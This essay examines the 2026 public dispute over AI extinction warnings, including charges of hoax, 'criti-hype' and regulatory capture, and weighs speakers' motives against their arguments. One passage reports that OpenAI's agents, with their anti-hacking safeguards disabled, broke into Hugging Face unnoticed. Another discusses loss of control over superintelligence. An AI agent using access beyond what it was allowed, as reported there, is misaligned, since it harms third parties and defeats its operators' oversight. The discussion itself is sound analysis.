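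Trump's supporters learn from these comparisons whom to distrust, but the comparisons contain no evidence about AI. The election theory also doesn't fit the history well, because hundreds of researchers and executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, when no national election was near.

The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson explained to reporters what Trump had meant. "We've all seen this movie before," he said. "A catastrophe is created. The media gets spun up." He said that everybody then claims we will be dead in ten years, and that this claim is the hoax.

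Johnson changed the accusation from hoax to false alarm. A hoax is a deliberate deception, but a person who wrongly predicts disaster is usually just mistaken. He argued that earlier predictions of mass death by some date had failed, and that this one looked the same and so would fail too. Past failures are a fair reason to start out doubtful. But Hubinger had not said that everyone would be dead in ten years, and his lowest figure put the chance at 10%.

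Even waiting ten years would not settle the matter. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of human extinction by 2036 is 10% or zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, that person should lower the probability that the 10% figure was right only from 50% to 47%, because survival was 90% likely even if it was.

The comparison with climate change was not new. In June a partisan newsletter had published The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, which also used the line about having seen this movie before. It lists predictions whose dates have passed, such as an ice-free Arctic, and points out that the climate writer Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement on AI. McKibben drew the opposite lesson, that people had ignored early warnings about the climate and should think the AI warning through. The most dramatic climate forecasts did badly, but the world has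 warmed roughly as much as mainstream models predicted.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful case from history. It finds hardly any popular fear of technological doom during the Industrial Revolution, or even in the decades after 1860, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. It concludes that such fears spread by some common pattern, whatever their merits, but grants that each prediction still needs its own assessment. Another possible explanation for the late start is that steam engines could not destroy civilization, and the first weapons that might do so arrived in 1945.

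### Criti-hype

Critics on the left also dismissed the warnings, calling them advertising. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who complains that an app can control its users' minds is repeating the company's boast without checking it. The complaint may outrage readers, but advertisers will take it as evidence that the app works. Vinsel has also accused academics of studying much-hyped new technologies instead of those already doing harm, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

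Richard Seymour applied the term to AI companies' own staff in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks their fear gives companies a reason to keep building ("the risk is the justification"), because each can say that less careful rivals would otherwise get there first.

That reasoning can be honest. Suppose an executive believes the risk of extinction is 10% if her company stays in the race and 12% if it drops out. She can fear the technology and still conclude she should build it. But if five companies reason this way because each considers itself the most careful, at least four are wrong, and their competition may have raised the risk for everyone.

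Seymour also argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own and so cannot come to want power. Readers can assess this argument without knowing anyone's motives. Like Andreessen's comparison with a toaster, it doesn't show that a model won't act to gain power, since a chess program has no wishes either but reliably does what it takes to win.

Seymour's complaint about exaggerated abilities is better. OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), a summary of his article, he objected that the work built on results by two mathematicians, that no reviewers had checked it, and that the institute offering a prize for the solution still considered the problem open.

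In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning of AI risk can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and investors may pay more for a technology that sounds all-powerful.

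The joke leaves out the part of the warning about control. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned, but a customer who wants help with emails needs a program that does as it is told. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, has also analysed more than seventy AI commercials and names empowerment and efficiency as their themes. So the companies seem to prefer helpfulness to doom in their commercials. Investors, though, might find danger more impressive than customers do.

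The accusation of regulatory capture is more specific. If AI is dangerous, the government may allow only a few large companies to build it. A safety rule that costs $100 million a year would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but would bankrupt a start-up with revenue of $20 million. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that a slowdown could give some companies time to increase their profits before selling shares. These incentives are real. But Trump asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their own businesses. If the rules would do that, asking for them goes against the company heads' interest, which makes the request more believable.

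### Real harms without extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, rejected the extinction scenario but defended Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complains of people who lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He thinks Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies make him a good witness to what people there believe, but not an authority on whether humanity will die.

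Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he objects that even a hostile one would need some way to kill every last person, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it could. He thinks people who warn of extinction underestimate humans and know little about war. This is a serious objection to warnings of extinction but a weaker one to warnings of a permanent loss of control, which wouldn't require killing everyone. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that a month later he predicted AI would cost lives and called the White House's reliance on self-regulation insufficient.

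Marcus also claims that investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all. Investment did grow over the same years as the warnings, but so did the products and their sales, and he offers no evidence to show which of these attracted the money.

The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, likewise believes that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. He wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images. He complains that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could kill everyone, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, an answer that required no inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%. Both complaints are fair, and journalists could have put those questions to the two men.

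Ball relies on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of the break-in. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the agents off at any time "had they been paying attention". They were not, and according to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and too late to stop it by switching them off.

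Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares such tests to crashing cars after removing the seatbelts and airbags, which would not show that cars are unsafe. The comparison is useful for judging the products that companies sell, which have the safeguards that the test removed, but less so for judging the companies themselves, because a car maker's crash tests do not usually damage other people's property.

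### Alexander's reply

In October, Scott Alexander used a post on Astral Codex Ten to answer three of the cynics' claims: that AI companies spread fear to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get rivals banned. He called all three clearly false and gave three reasons.

His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, as well as Hinton, Bengio and several people who had left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

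This is good evidence that company marketing is not the only source of the worry. It doesn't show that people outside the companies are "just as worried" as those inside, because the survey result he quotes doesn't compare the two groups. Some of his independent witnesses are also less independent than they look. Hinton spent years at Google, and Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI. They no longer have a company to promote, but they may have formed their opinions among the same colleagues.

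Alexander's second reason is that the company heads gave the same warnings before they ran AI companies. Amodei debated the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Alexander says Musk had no AI ventures then, which is slightly wrong. Musk had invested in the AI company DeepMind, though he said he did so to keep an eye on the technology.

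These dates make it very unlikely that the three men invented the fear to sell their products. Commerce may still have played a part, because investors may favor founders who already hold such beliefs. Suppose 100 people want to start AI companies. Twenty believe AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, and 80 expect a useful tool. If investors fund half of the first group and 5% of the second, believers will lead ten companies and the others will lead four. Believers would then make up 71% of company heads, compared with 20% of applicants, without anyone having lied or changed their mind.

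This kind of selection cannot explain why academics worry, since they did not need the investors' money. Alexander's first two reasons therefore support each other. But they refute only the claim of a deliberate plot, which neither Seymour nor Serazio made. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and nothing Amodei wrote in 2013 is relevant to that claim. Seymour himself cites the early fears as part of the founders' stated reason for starting OpenAI.

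Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of September support him on advertising, since the warnings led the president to call demands for regulation treasonous, brought frightened legislators to Soares's meeting and gave critics new reasons to distrust the companies. A marketing department would probably not have planned that. But companies sometimes make foolish plans, and regulatory capture doesn't have to begin with a plot. Large companies can wait until other people's fear has led to a law and then send lobbyists to shape it. On the charge that warnings distract from present harms, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about those harms, at least in the short term.

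The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related argument in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He says AI companies discourage their employees from speaking publicly about extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if they were using the subject as advertising. This is only modest evidence against the advertising theory, because most companies prefer executives to speak for them, even on subjects they want to promote.

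### What a speaker's motive can show

People who deny the risk have interests too. Jensen Huang, who sells chips to AI companies, took a call from Trump on stage so that Trump could tell an audience of investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu suggests that Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the AI risk claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Barnett is the same writer who criticized analogies about AI. People without a company may still have a book, a podcast or a research grant that depends on their side of the argument.

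Motives matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Suppose a company head who profits from sounding alarmed would give a warning 90% of the time if he believed it and 60% of the time if he didn't. His warning multiplies the odds that he believes it by 1.5, so a listener who thought this 50% likely should now think it 60% likely. A researcher who has to give up a fortune to speak might do so 10% of the time if she believed the warning and 0.5% of the time if she didn't. Her warning multiplies the odds by 20, so the same listener should go from 50% to about 95%.

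These are odds that the speaker believes the warning. People have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be wrong, so the speaker's belief does not show that the warning is true.

An argument is different because a listener can check it without trusting the person who made it. If an engineer who works for a rival builder calculates that a bridge cannot carry its load, her motive is a reason to check the figures carefully and ask what she left out, but it doesn't make a correct calculation wrong. Marcus's question about how a machine would kill everyone and Seymour's claim that models have no goals deserve answers whoever raises them, and so does the case that Soares and Yudkowsky make.

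Much of the evidence about AI is part testimony and part argument. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model or read all the records of a break-in, so they depend partly on what the company tells them and have good reason to want independent investigators. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future took a similar position. She told people not to trust "self-interested billionaires" but to take seriously that the technology they build is dangerous, and she wanted Congress to impose strict regulation.

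Some people also ask why anyone who fears AI would help to build it. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, suggested to The Irish Times that executives' fortunes and bunkers may make them feel safer than they are. She compared them with bankers before 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's money. If she is right, executives could believe the warning and still carry on, though this would reflect poorly on their judgement. In November, people worried about AI also disagreed among themselves over this. Alexander opposed telling every worried employee to quit, including those working on safety, because it could leave the companies less careful. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

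### "Doomers" and "deniers"

Sacks complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Marcus calls Coxon a card-carrying member of the "Doomer" party. The word covers people who disagree widely about the risk. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Hubinger's stated figure was above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects humanity to survive and wants to improve the odds, and people buy fire insurance for the same reason without being called doomers.

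The label "doomer" also implies that the speaker is gloomy by temperament, so people who hear it may not bother to find out what the speaker predicted or how likely the speaker thought it was. It can discourage people from taking milder positions too, since a legislator who wants companies to report break-ins may not want to be called a doomer.

The other side uses the label "deniers" in the same way. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) borrows the word from the debate over climate change, where it usually refers to people who reject the evidence. The word suggests that scientists have settled the question of AI risk, which they haven't. It also puts Marcus, who wants more regulation, in the same group as Trump.

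The labels also do not follow party lines as neatly as Trump's posts imply. Eight days before it ran Seymour's article, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats AI's existential risks as real and calls for limits on the industry's power. Blix and Glimmer, also writing from the left, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling AI a scam or its dangers advertising is inadequate for understanding what is happening.

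### Sceptics after the summer

The incidents did not persuade several of the best-known sceptics that extinction was a serious prospect. LeCun blamed them on badly designed enclosures, and Marcus kept his earlier view. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI was a "made-up risk" from science fiction, about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so underrating the machines can't be his reason for dismissing the danger.

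The psychologist Steven Pinker also remained unpersuaded in an October exchange with Alexander. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander answered that AI models which do better at one task tend to do better at others, and that Pinker had wrongly doubted their progress since 2019. This is a good reply to the idea that AI will soon stop improving, but a poor one to the point about experiments, which could slow down even a very clever machine. Alexander also described the Navier–Stokes problem as "recently solved" by AI, without mentioning the doubts Seymour had raised a month before.

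Some sceptics did change their minds, but on narrower points. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions, and Etzioni argued for stricter limits on what agents can access. People who blame careless engineers and people who fear uncontrollable machines would both have expected a break-in like this one, so it gives neither group much reason to adopt the other's view.

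Trump began to promote AI as "Super Intelligence". At the end of September he signed an order telling his administration to use the term, and he used it in a voluntary safety accord with technology companies. On 28 November he complained that a Fox News presenter kept calling it "artificial" and announced that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory, according to indy100's *Trump sparks free speech concerns with latest ‘super intelligence’ push*. Marcus thinks the danger is distant partly because superintelligence does not exist yet, whereas Trump says it is already here and calls the danger a hoax.
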